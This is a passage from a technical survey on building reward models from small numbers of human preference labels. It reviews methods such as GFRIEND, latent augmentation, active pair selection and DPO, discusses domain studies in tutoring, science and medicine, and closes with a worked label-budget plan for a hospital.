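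Labels contributed far more when the model's own judgement was badly biased. For a new benchmark, PreferenceHack, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini lengthen wrong answers without correcting them. When prompted to choose between these and shorter correct answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 1.4% of the time and GPT-4o 3.9%. Steering with 80 labels raised Qwen's accuracy to 78.4%. However, always picking the shorter answer would probably score close to 100% on this test, so the model may have learned to prefer short answers without getting any better at checking facts. A written instruction to ignore length might also have helped, without requiring any labels.

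### Training a model to explain its choices

*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) turns each label into several training examples. The researchers first fine-tune a language model on questions with written reasoning. The model then judges each labelled pair several times, with different prompts and random seeds, without seeing the label. The researchers accept the judgements that agree with the label, reject the others, and pair every accepted judgement with every rejected one. If two of five judgements agree with the label, this gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Further training on these pairs makes the accepted judgements more probable and the rejected ones less so.

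If all five judgements are right, or all five are wrong, they can't form a pair, so the method trains only on comparisons where the model's verdicts differ.

The researchers also give some pairs more weight. They call a judgement strong if its wording was highly probable under the model and weak if it was not, and assign levels g of 2 and 1 to strong and weak accepted judgements, and −2 and −1 to strong and weak rejected ones. A pair's weight is

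w = ln(1 + e^(α|g⁺ − g⁻|)),

where α is a positive constant. Pairs of two strong judgements therefore count more than pairs of two weak ones, but never more than twice as much, whatever the value of α.

The method was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 3,000 comparisons. The medical test used a separate 3,000 comparisons built from an online consultation service, with 500 more held out.

| Test set | Same model, no labels | Scalar reward model, 3,000 labels | GFRIEND, 3,000 labels | GPT-4o, no labels |
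|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 65.0% | 61.2% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.9% | 46.7% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.4% | 44.2% | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| Medical questions | 51.0% | 68.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

On RewardBench, the untrained model already had about half of the trained model's lead over chance, but on medical questions it started at chance, so nearly all of the lead came from training. A team with access to GPT-4o would still have gained little, because a 2-point difference on 500 pairs could easily be due to luck.

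Two of the baselines look too low. The scalar reward model scored below 50% on two test sets, although Scheurer and colleagues reached 67% on their own task with a third as many labels. GPT-4o's score is also lower than the 86.7% Liu and colleagues give it on RewardBench, which would put it 6 points ahead of GFRIEND.

In the method's ablation, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 66.2% when Zhao and colleagues kept the repeated judgements but dropped the weights. It is also hard to see how weighting some pairs up to twice as much as others could add 18 points. Nor do they say where the written reasoning in the first step came from. If a stronger model wrote it, part of the gain came from that model's judgement rather than from the 3,000 labels.

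### Making new comparisons from labelled ones

Another method adds artificial comparisons without writing or labelling any new text. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) start with the hidden state that a frozen language model produces for each labelled answer, which has 4,096 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. They train a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses the hidden state to 16 numbers and reconstructs it. An extra term in its loss pushes preferred and rejected answers apart in the compressed space.

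To create new examples, the method adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible results and expands them back to 4,096 entries. A noisy copy of a preferred answer keeps the label "preferred". The method then trains a small network to score both the real and the artificial hidden states.

The researchers measured success by the average gold score of each reward model's best-of-16 choices. Higher scores are better, but the scale has no fixed zero.

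| Data | Real labels only | With artificial comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels, chatbot answers | 0.68 | 0.93 (dataset 4 times as large) |
| 1,000 labels, chatbot answers | 1.43 | 2.20 (8 times as large) |
| 1,000 labels, summaries | 0.78 | 1.48 (8 times as large) |

In the first column, which uses no artificial data, the gold score for chatbot answers doubled as the number of labels rose from 100 to 1,000, so a small network on frozen features was learning well before 2,000 labels. The results don't include a score for random choices, so they don't show whether the network had learned anything from the first 100.

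Artificial comparisons add no information about what people prefer, which still comes entirely from the human labels. They help if answers that are close together in the compressed space are also similar in quality. Compression probably matters more than the number of copies, because adding noise directly to the language model's 4,096 entries brought almost no improvement. In the toy model used earlier, reducing 4,096 features to 16 would raise accuracy at 1,000 comparisons from 62% to 95%, provided the 16 kept everything relevant to the reward. Real features are unlikely to compress so well, but the example shows that fewer unknowns can make up for fewer labels.

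Tao and colleagues also derive a minimum of 66 labels above which artificial data should help, but their algebra contains a mistake. They compare upper bounds on the error with and without artificial data. With unlimited artificial data, and using the constants they estimated, the ratio of the two bounds is

0.37 × N^0.24,

where N is the number of real labels. Artificial data improves the bound only if this ratio is below 1, which requires N to be below 66, not above it. At 1,000 labels the ratio is 1.9, so the theory does not predict the improvement they measured. A larger upper bound does not mean a larger error, so this leaves the experiments intact, but the figure of 66 should not be taken as a threshold.

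### Using human labels to guide AI labels

A team can also use its human labels to improve a much larger set of AI labels. Liu and colleagues did this at a very large scale for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They started with a public dataset of 80,000 comparisons, had people verify part of it, and then repeated the following steps eight times.

First, they trained a reward model on AI-labelled comparisons and tested it on human-labelled ones. For each comparison it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from an unverified pool. If it was right with confidence p, they retrieved 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a correct prediction at 90% confidence added one pair. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled comparisons in their prompts as examples. A final, fully automatic stage extended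 the process to a pool of 40 million pairs and kept 26 million.

In a test of the first round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over AI judgement alone, so one human label can help in judging several similar cases.

Human labels improved the reward model much more when annotators had better guidance and tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Guidelines written for each comparison raised the gain to 1.1, and a full protocol with search engines, code execution and other tools raised it to 3.2. The same annotators labelled a different subset under each condition, but before this labelling, reward models trained on the three subsets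 had differed by at most 0.6 points.

The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 76.5% for Claude Opus 4 as a prompted judge. A reward model can therefore beat a much larger prompted model from the same year, but this one was trained on 26 million comparisons. Its results show that human labels can correct AI judgement, but not how few are enough.

### Choosing which answers to compare

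Melikidze and colleagues tried to choose more useful pairs to label instead of adding labels. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they generated answers with 30 language models and picked two answers for the judge to score. Their selector is a frozen language model with 20 small heads that start from different random weights. The average of the heads' scores, r, estimates an answer's quality, and their standard deviation, σ, measures the uncertainty. Each answer has a plausible range from r − βσ to r + βσ, where β is a constant. After every 64 prompts, they retrained the heads on the labels collected so far.

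Two selection methods, DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), look for pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB subtracts the bottom of one answer's estimated quality range from the top of another's and picks the pair with the largest difference. DRTS draws a random value from each answer's range and takes the answer with the highest value, then draws again and takes the answer with the lowest.

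The researchers trained new 8-billion-parameter reward models on the selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2.

| How the pairs were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 29.0% |
| Older methods that look for the best answers | 51.4% and 52.0% |
| At random | 56.8% |
| DRTS | 60.2% |
| DeltaUCB | 62.9% |

Random selection did well, possibly because it kept the answers varied. The older methods did worse than random because they often paired two excellent answers. DeltaUCB also beat random selection by 2 to 4 points on three other sets of prompts. But its advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, reward models trained on DeltaUCB's pairs averaged about 57%, roughly the same as the single result for random pairs. The repeated runs might have used different settings.

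Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match models trained on the full dataset without active selection. That is the number needed to reach a high score, not the minimum for learning anything. The smallest datasets the researchers discuss contain 5,000 pairs, so their results do not directly show whether there is a threshold at 2,000.

The selector also depended on a lot of earlier preference data. Its frozen language model was the 4-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already been trained on 26 million comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that this model scores 75.5% on RewardBench 2. The judge that supplied the labels scored 74.4%. A team with either model would already have a better general reward model than any the experiment produced. Active selection might still be worthwhile for preferences that neither model has learned, but this experiment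 didn't test that because all its labels came from the judge.

### Does skipping the reward model avoid the threshold?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus a KL penalty of strength λ. The policy that achieves this goal gives each answer y the probability

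π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where π_ref is the original policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ ln Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. Developers can put the remaining logarithms into the pairwise logistic loss and train the policy to minimise it. The policy then also serves as a reward model, and an answer's reward depends on how much training has raised or lowered its probability.

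At the start of DPO training, π equals π_ref, so every answer has the same implied reward and the loss is exactly ln 2. DPO therefore begins at chance, like a reward model whose head has all its weights at zero, and it learns from the same labels. If those labels contain too little information for any method, DPO will fail too. But it could avoid a threshold caused by adding a new head, because it uses the language model's existing output layer.

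A threshold would be harder to notice with DPO because researchers measure success by the policy's benchmark scores. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, the policy averaged 50.6% on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness before it saw any comparisons. If it learned nothing from the first 500 comparisons, it would still score 50.6% and look competent. The accuracy of its implied rewards on held-out comparisons would reveal the lack of learning, but Melikidze and colleagues did not report it.

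DPO with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat DPO with 60,000 random pairs. Part of this difference comes from DPO itself. With the full set of random pairs, the benchmark average rose by 4.6 points under DPO but by 12.3 under IPO, a related method with a different loss. DPO gained 12.7 points with DRTS and 12.0 with DeltaUCB, so changing the loss alone closed almost the whole gap.

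DPO can also improve a policy without anyone judging the answers. In one baseline, the researchers always paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and treated the larger model's answer as better. DPO on these pairs raised the benchmark average by 13.7 points, more than any method that used the judge. Reward models trained on the same pairs gained only 10.0 points on RewardBench 2, while those trained on random pairs labelled by the judge gained 27.8.

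Fast progress under DPO is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned what a particular group of people prefers. The policy may instead have learned to write more like a stronger model, which helps on general benchmarks. If a hospital's doctors wanted something that stronger models don't already do, the policy could make the same gains on those benchmarks before it had learned anything from the doctors' choices.

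## Aligning a model to a specialised domain on a small budget

A reward model for a specialised field can be inaccurate because it has seen too few comparisons, because the experts disagree, or because it lacks the knowledge to see why one answer is better. How often two experts agree helps to tell these apart. If they agree on a share A of pairs, and their errors are random and independent, even a perfect model would match one expert's labels only

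(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

of the time. This follows from the earlier formula for label noise. The ceiling is 73% when experts agree on 61% of pairs, and 89% when they agree on 80%.

### Mathematics tutoring

In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained reward models to judge how well an AI tutor responds to a pupil's mistake. They started with a public collection of tutor replies that annotators had rated on eight qualities, such as whether the reply locates the mistake. They ranked the replies by a weighted sum of their ratings, which gave them 2,979 training comparisons without new labels. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite replies to make them better or worse, which added 11,346 synthetic comparisons. The test set contained 414 pairs based on the choices of four annotators.

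| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompted language models, no training (337 of the pairs) | 58% to 66% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 64% |
| 0.5-billion model, 2,979 ranked comparisons | 68% |
| 0.5-billion model, 11,346 synthetic comparisons | 69% |
| 0.5-billion model, ranked comparisons plus 833 synthetic ones about locating mistakes | 74% |

The 74% is probably too high. It is the best result from many data combinations compared on the same test pairs, and models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters reached only 70% with the same data. A fairer conclusion is that training on about 3,000 cheap comparisons let a very small model match or beat much larger prompted models.

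Annotator disagreement doesn't explain why accuracy stopped near 70%. The annotators' agreement beyond chance (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.72. If they had chosen between two equally likely options, that would mean 86% raw agreement. They could also call a tie, so this is approximate, but it puts the ceiling on accuracy near 90%.

A mismatch between the training labels and human judgement is a more likely cause. In one example, the annotators preferred "Great try! What was your first step?" to a reply that explained the order of operations, because the question made the pupil do the reasoning, but the explanation scored much higher in the weighted ratings. More comparisons from the same formula would repeat this error. The annotators were computer scientists and language-technology researchers, so the test doesn't show whether teachers would agree with the model.

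### Scientists' ratings of hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked researchers to rate five AI-generated hypotheses related to their own recent papers. A total of 5,259 scientists gave usable ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Comparing each scientist's five hypotheses with one another gives ten pairs, but a model trained on all ten overfit severely, with about 90% accuracy on the training data and less than 60% on the test data. The team therefore used only four pairs per scientist, or at most about 21,000 for each quality.

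A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model peaked at 61.5%, and a 32-billion-parameter one trained with the same settings levelled off at about 60.4%. The standard error on 5,000 test pairs is 0.7 points, so the gap may be due to chance, but the larger model showed no advantage. Models trained on a single field sometimes did better. The biology model reached 69% on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability.

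Prompted judges that scored each hypothesis separately got between 30% and 55% of pairs right. They often gave both hypotheses the same score, which counted as a mistake, so the lowest results do not mean that the judges' preferences were the reverse of the scientists'. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 30% on novelty this way but 53% when it had to choose between two hypotheses. If it tied on 43% of pairs and was right on 53% of the rest, it would get 30% overall. A team that tests a prompted judge should give half credit for ties, or ask the judge to choose between the two hypotheses in both orders.

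Bao and colleagues point out that their reward models beat the 61.0% agreement between independent peer reviewers. But that figure comes from a different task, reviewing conference papers, and even if raters agreed only 61% of the time, a perfect model could reach 73%. A shortage of comparisons probably doesn't explain the general model's 61%, since it had thousands. Inconsistent ratings and missing knowledge are both plausible explanations. Asking some scientists to rate the same hypotheses again a month later would show how consistent their ratings are.

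Chemistry had the least data, and its specialised model scored 48% on feasibility, compared with 59% for the model trained on all fields. This looks like a data threshold, though poor training settings may have caused part of the failure. The chemistry model's accuracy on its own training data was only 56%, so it had barely fitted that data. The comparison used one learning rate for every field, and a later search found that chemistry did best with a rate six times lower.

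### Automatically built comparisons of research ideas

In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on 19,670 comparisons of research ideas. They built the comparisons automatically from past peer reviews, citation counts and synthetic examples. Training took one pass through the data in batches of 256, or about 77 steps.

| Test | Best IdeaReward model | Best alternative | General reward models |
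|---|---|---|---|
| Which submission did a conference accept? | 67.8% | 62.8% | 48% to 52% |
| Which paper gained citations faster? | 72.4% | 60.6% | 44% to 51% |

The general reward models scored at or below chance, so skill at judging chatbot answers did not transfer to research ideas. Training on one kind of label also transferred poorly to another. SciJudge, a model trained on citation data, scored highest among the alternatives on citations but only 51.6% on conference decisions. The labels could be improved, since people who judged the ideas directly agreed with the papers' outcomes in 84.5% of 200 cases.

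IdeaReward also agreed with experts on 98% to 100% of 50 pairs that each had one human-written and one AI-written idea. Its training data contained such pairs, so it may simply have learned to recognise AI writing. It agreed with experts on up to 94% of 50 pairs in which both ideas were AI-written, compared with 91% for a prompted Qwen model with no training on the task.

The advantage was less clear in practical use. Xin and colleagues tested IdeaReward, which was trained on nearly 20,000 comparisons, against GPT-5.5, a strong judge that needed none. For each of 60 topics, both models chose the best of seven ideas. Excluding ties, experts preferred IdeaReward's choice 63% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

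### Medicine and counselling

No one seems to have published a learning curve for a medical reward model trained on a few hundred expert comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used 3,000 medical comparisons, which gives only one point on such a curve. They mostly limited the data to one specialty or disease area, which probably made the task easier than judging medical answers in general.

*MedGUIDE* (2025) describes a project with a smaller budget. Six experts scored 500 multiple-choice questions about clinical decisions from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The resulting 2,500 scores contain more information than 500 comparisons would. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these scores for five passes, then used it to rate the other 15,500 questions. Human annotators later agreed with over 96% of a sample of general quality ratings produced by four prompted language models, but this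 figure doesn't measure how well the reward model learned from the 500 questions.

Experts in some fields agree often enough for a reward model to learn a lot from their preferences. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two experts compared 200 pairs of counselling responses and agreed on 87%, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy at about 93%. Adding counselling comparisons to a general preference dataset improved the reward models on counselling and on other tests.

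A cheap way to build medical comparisons is to label an existing reference answer as better than whatever the model writes. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes a problem with this method in models that answer questions about medical images. The reference answers were usually shorter and more structured than the model's own, and training on these pairs taught the model to copy their length. Its accuracy on the comparisons rose without any gain in medical accuracy. A hospital that pairs doctors' summaries with AI drafts could have the same problem. Comparing two AI drafts, or an AI draft with a doctor's corrected version of it, keeps the style similar.

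### Many cheap labels or a few expert ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between cheap and expert labels. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, supplied by a small language model, at $0.10. They trained a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters and a new, randomly initialised head on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as science questions.

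The table shows their results, with the approximate number of labels that each budget would buy at the best mix.

| Budget | Correct labels | Weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 0 | 650 | 70% |
| $257 | 130 | 1,200 | 77% |
| $1,025 | 980 | 420 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 4,100 | 0 | 87% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on the smallest budgets, a mixture worked best on mid-sized ones, and from about $1,000 nearly all the money was best spent on correct labels. The toy model from earlier sections suggests why. If a quarter of weak labels are wrong at random, each is worth a quarter of a correct one but costs a tenth as much, so a dollar buys 2.5 times the information. But a weak labeller also makes systematic mistakes, which don't cancel out with more labels. Once the model being trained has learned what the weak labeller knows, only better labels can improve it.

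On a $65 budget, putting two labelled examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, and it hardly mattered whether those examples were correct. Results also depended on the base model. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, 256 correct labels were enough to elicit most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but even 1,024 did not reliably do the same for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini, which kept its original output layer, reached 92% with ten labels.

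These dollar amounts don't transfer directly to expert preferences. The weak labeller had learned from 8,000 correct labels, and the budgets leave out their cost. Mallen and Belrose also say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that are hard for human experts. A reader commenting on the LessWrong summary of *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* wanted more methods, cleaner comparisons of model sizes, and preference data from difficult tasks. The reader also suggested testing human labellers, because their mistakes may differ from a weak model's. A medical student and a small language model might both be right 75% of the time, but the student's mistakes could be much easier or harder to correct than the model's.

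### Weighting general data towards the target

Expert comparisons can also help a team choose which existing data to learn from. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every general comparison i a weight w_i, which multiplies its loss during training. All the weights start at 1, and the method then repeats three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the weighted general data.
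2. Measure its loss on a small target set, and calculate how that loss would change if each weight were slightly higher. This means differentiating through the training steps themselves.
3. Update each weight to max(0, w_i − η × ∂L/∂w_i), where L is the target loss and η is the size of the adjustment.

A comparison that helps the model on the target set gains weight, and one that hurts loses it.

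The researchers used 155,577 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, with a target set of 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. Weighting reduced a 0.5-billion-parameter model's test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. If the models with and without weighting were calibrated and equally confident on every pair, accuracy would have risen from 62% to 75%. Some of the improvement in loss may have come from better calibration instead.

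A team can also train directly on its target comparisons. Driss and colleagues tested how to divide these between training and setting the weights, using 33,000 general comparisons as a base. Reserving 250 for the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than using all of them for either purpose, at every budget they tried, from about 1,700 target comparisons to 6,796.

A few hundred comparisons from the target domain can't determine thousands of model weights, but they may be enough to identify which general data would move those weights in the right direction. The researchers proved this for a simplified linear problem with fewer target examples than features. If the general labels are slightly biased, training on them and then fine-tuning on the target data leaves a permanent error. Selecting the right subset of general data removes this error as the general data grows,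 though the proof assumes a perfect search over subsets.

Adding 110,000 AI labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human labels beat the human labels alone only when the method weighted them. Weights learned on a small model can be reused, and they improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, a model cannot learn a domain's preferences, such as those of a hospital's doctors, through weighting if no comparison in the general data reflects them.

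### Planning a budget of 1,500 labels

Suppose a hospital wants a reward model for discharge summaries and can pay doctors for 1,500 judgements. It could divide them as follows.

| Use | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 1,000 |
| Test comparisons | 300 |
| Second opinions on 100 of the test comparisons | 100 |
| Final check of the chosen summaries | 100 |

The hospital should buy the test labels first and make sure no patient's records appear in both the training and test sets. With 300 test pairs, the standard error near chance is 2.9 points, so a model needs to score about 56% to stand out from guessing. The second opinions serve only to estimate the accuracy ceiling. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, for comparing two models, it is a better use of money to label more items once than fewer items repeatedly.

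The hospital should next measure the accuracy it can get without training. It should test a public reward model, the strongest language model it can prompt with the doctors' written criteria, and a rule that picks the longer summary. Suppose the prompted model scores 66% and the doctors agree on 80 of the 100 repeated pairs. The ceiling on accuracy is then about 89%, although with only 100 pairs it could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

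The hospital then trains reward models on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 comparisons, starting from a model with preference pretraining. It trains five models at each size, using different random seeds and, below 1,000, different subsets of the comparisons. Every run uses the same number of optimiser steps, so that the models trained on less data aren't also undertrained. The hospital can choose the learning rate without using the test set by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a fifth of the training data. Suppose the average test accuracies are 55%, 58%, 62% and 65%.

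Averaging five runs reduces the random variation from training but not from the choice of test pairs, because every run is tested on the same 300. The 65% still has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the reward model and the prompted judge are indistinguishable. The rise from 55% to 65% is better evidence that the model is learning from the labels.

If accuracy kept rising by about 3 points with each doubling of the data, the reward model would need roughly 4,000 training comparisons to reach 71%. The extra 3,000 would cost twice the original budget, and the gains may shrink before accuracy reaches that level. The hospital should first try options that need no new labels, such as a stronger base model, weighted general data, or an average of the reward model's and the judge's scores. Averaging helps most if the two make different mistakes. In the tutoring study, models trained on ranked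 and synthetic data had similar accuracy but shared only about 30% of their errors.

Other results would call for different decisions.

| Result | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy still rising, doctors mostly agree | Too few comparisons | Buy more labels if the expected gain is worth the price |
| Accuracy flat, doctors agree on about 60% | Inconsistent labels | Write clearer criteria, show doctors the full record, and pair less similar summaries |
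| Accuracy flat, doctors agree, training accuracy high | Missing knowledge or features | Change the base model or add the missing facts to its input |
| Training accuracy close to 50% | Poor training settings | Change the learning rate or train for longer |
| Prompted judge clearly better at every size | Labels add too little | Stop and use the judge |

If doctors often reject summaries because of a wrong dose, the hospital can test whether the reward model is missing that information by adding the correct dose to its input. If accuracy on those pairs rises sharply, the model lacked the fact, and collecting thousands of extra comparisons would have been an expensive way to supply it.

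### Using a weak reward model safely

In the earlier best-of-16 example, a reward model with 55% accuracy raised true quality by 0.28 standard deviations. A model with 65% accuracy would raise it by 0.80. Either model's own scores would rise by 1.77, greatly overstating the improvement in true quality.

Reinforcement learning is riskier, and the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how soon a weak reward model starts to do harm. If the initial rate of improvement, α, is proportional to the gain from mild selection, it would be about a third as large for the 55% model as for the 65% one. With the same β, true quality would peak at about a ninth of the KL divergence, and the total gain would also be about a ninth as large. Beyond that point, the summaries might look more fluent and complete while containing more wrong doses.

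The hospital can use the last 100 judgements to guard against this. In each one, a doctor compares the reward model's pick from 16 summaries with a randomly chosen summary, without knowing which is which. If doctors err 11% of the time, they should prefer the 65% model's picks about 67% of the time and the 55% model's about 56%. The standard error is 5 points, so the check would usually show that the 65% model beats random choice, but would usually fail to show this for the 55% model. If the doctors show no clear preference for the reward model's picks, the hospital should not train a policy against that model.
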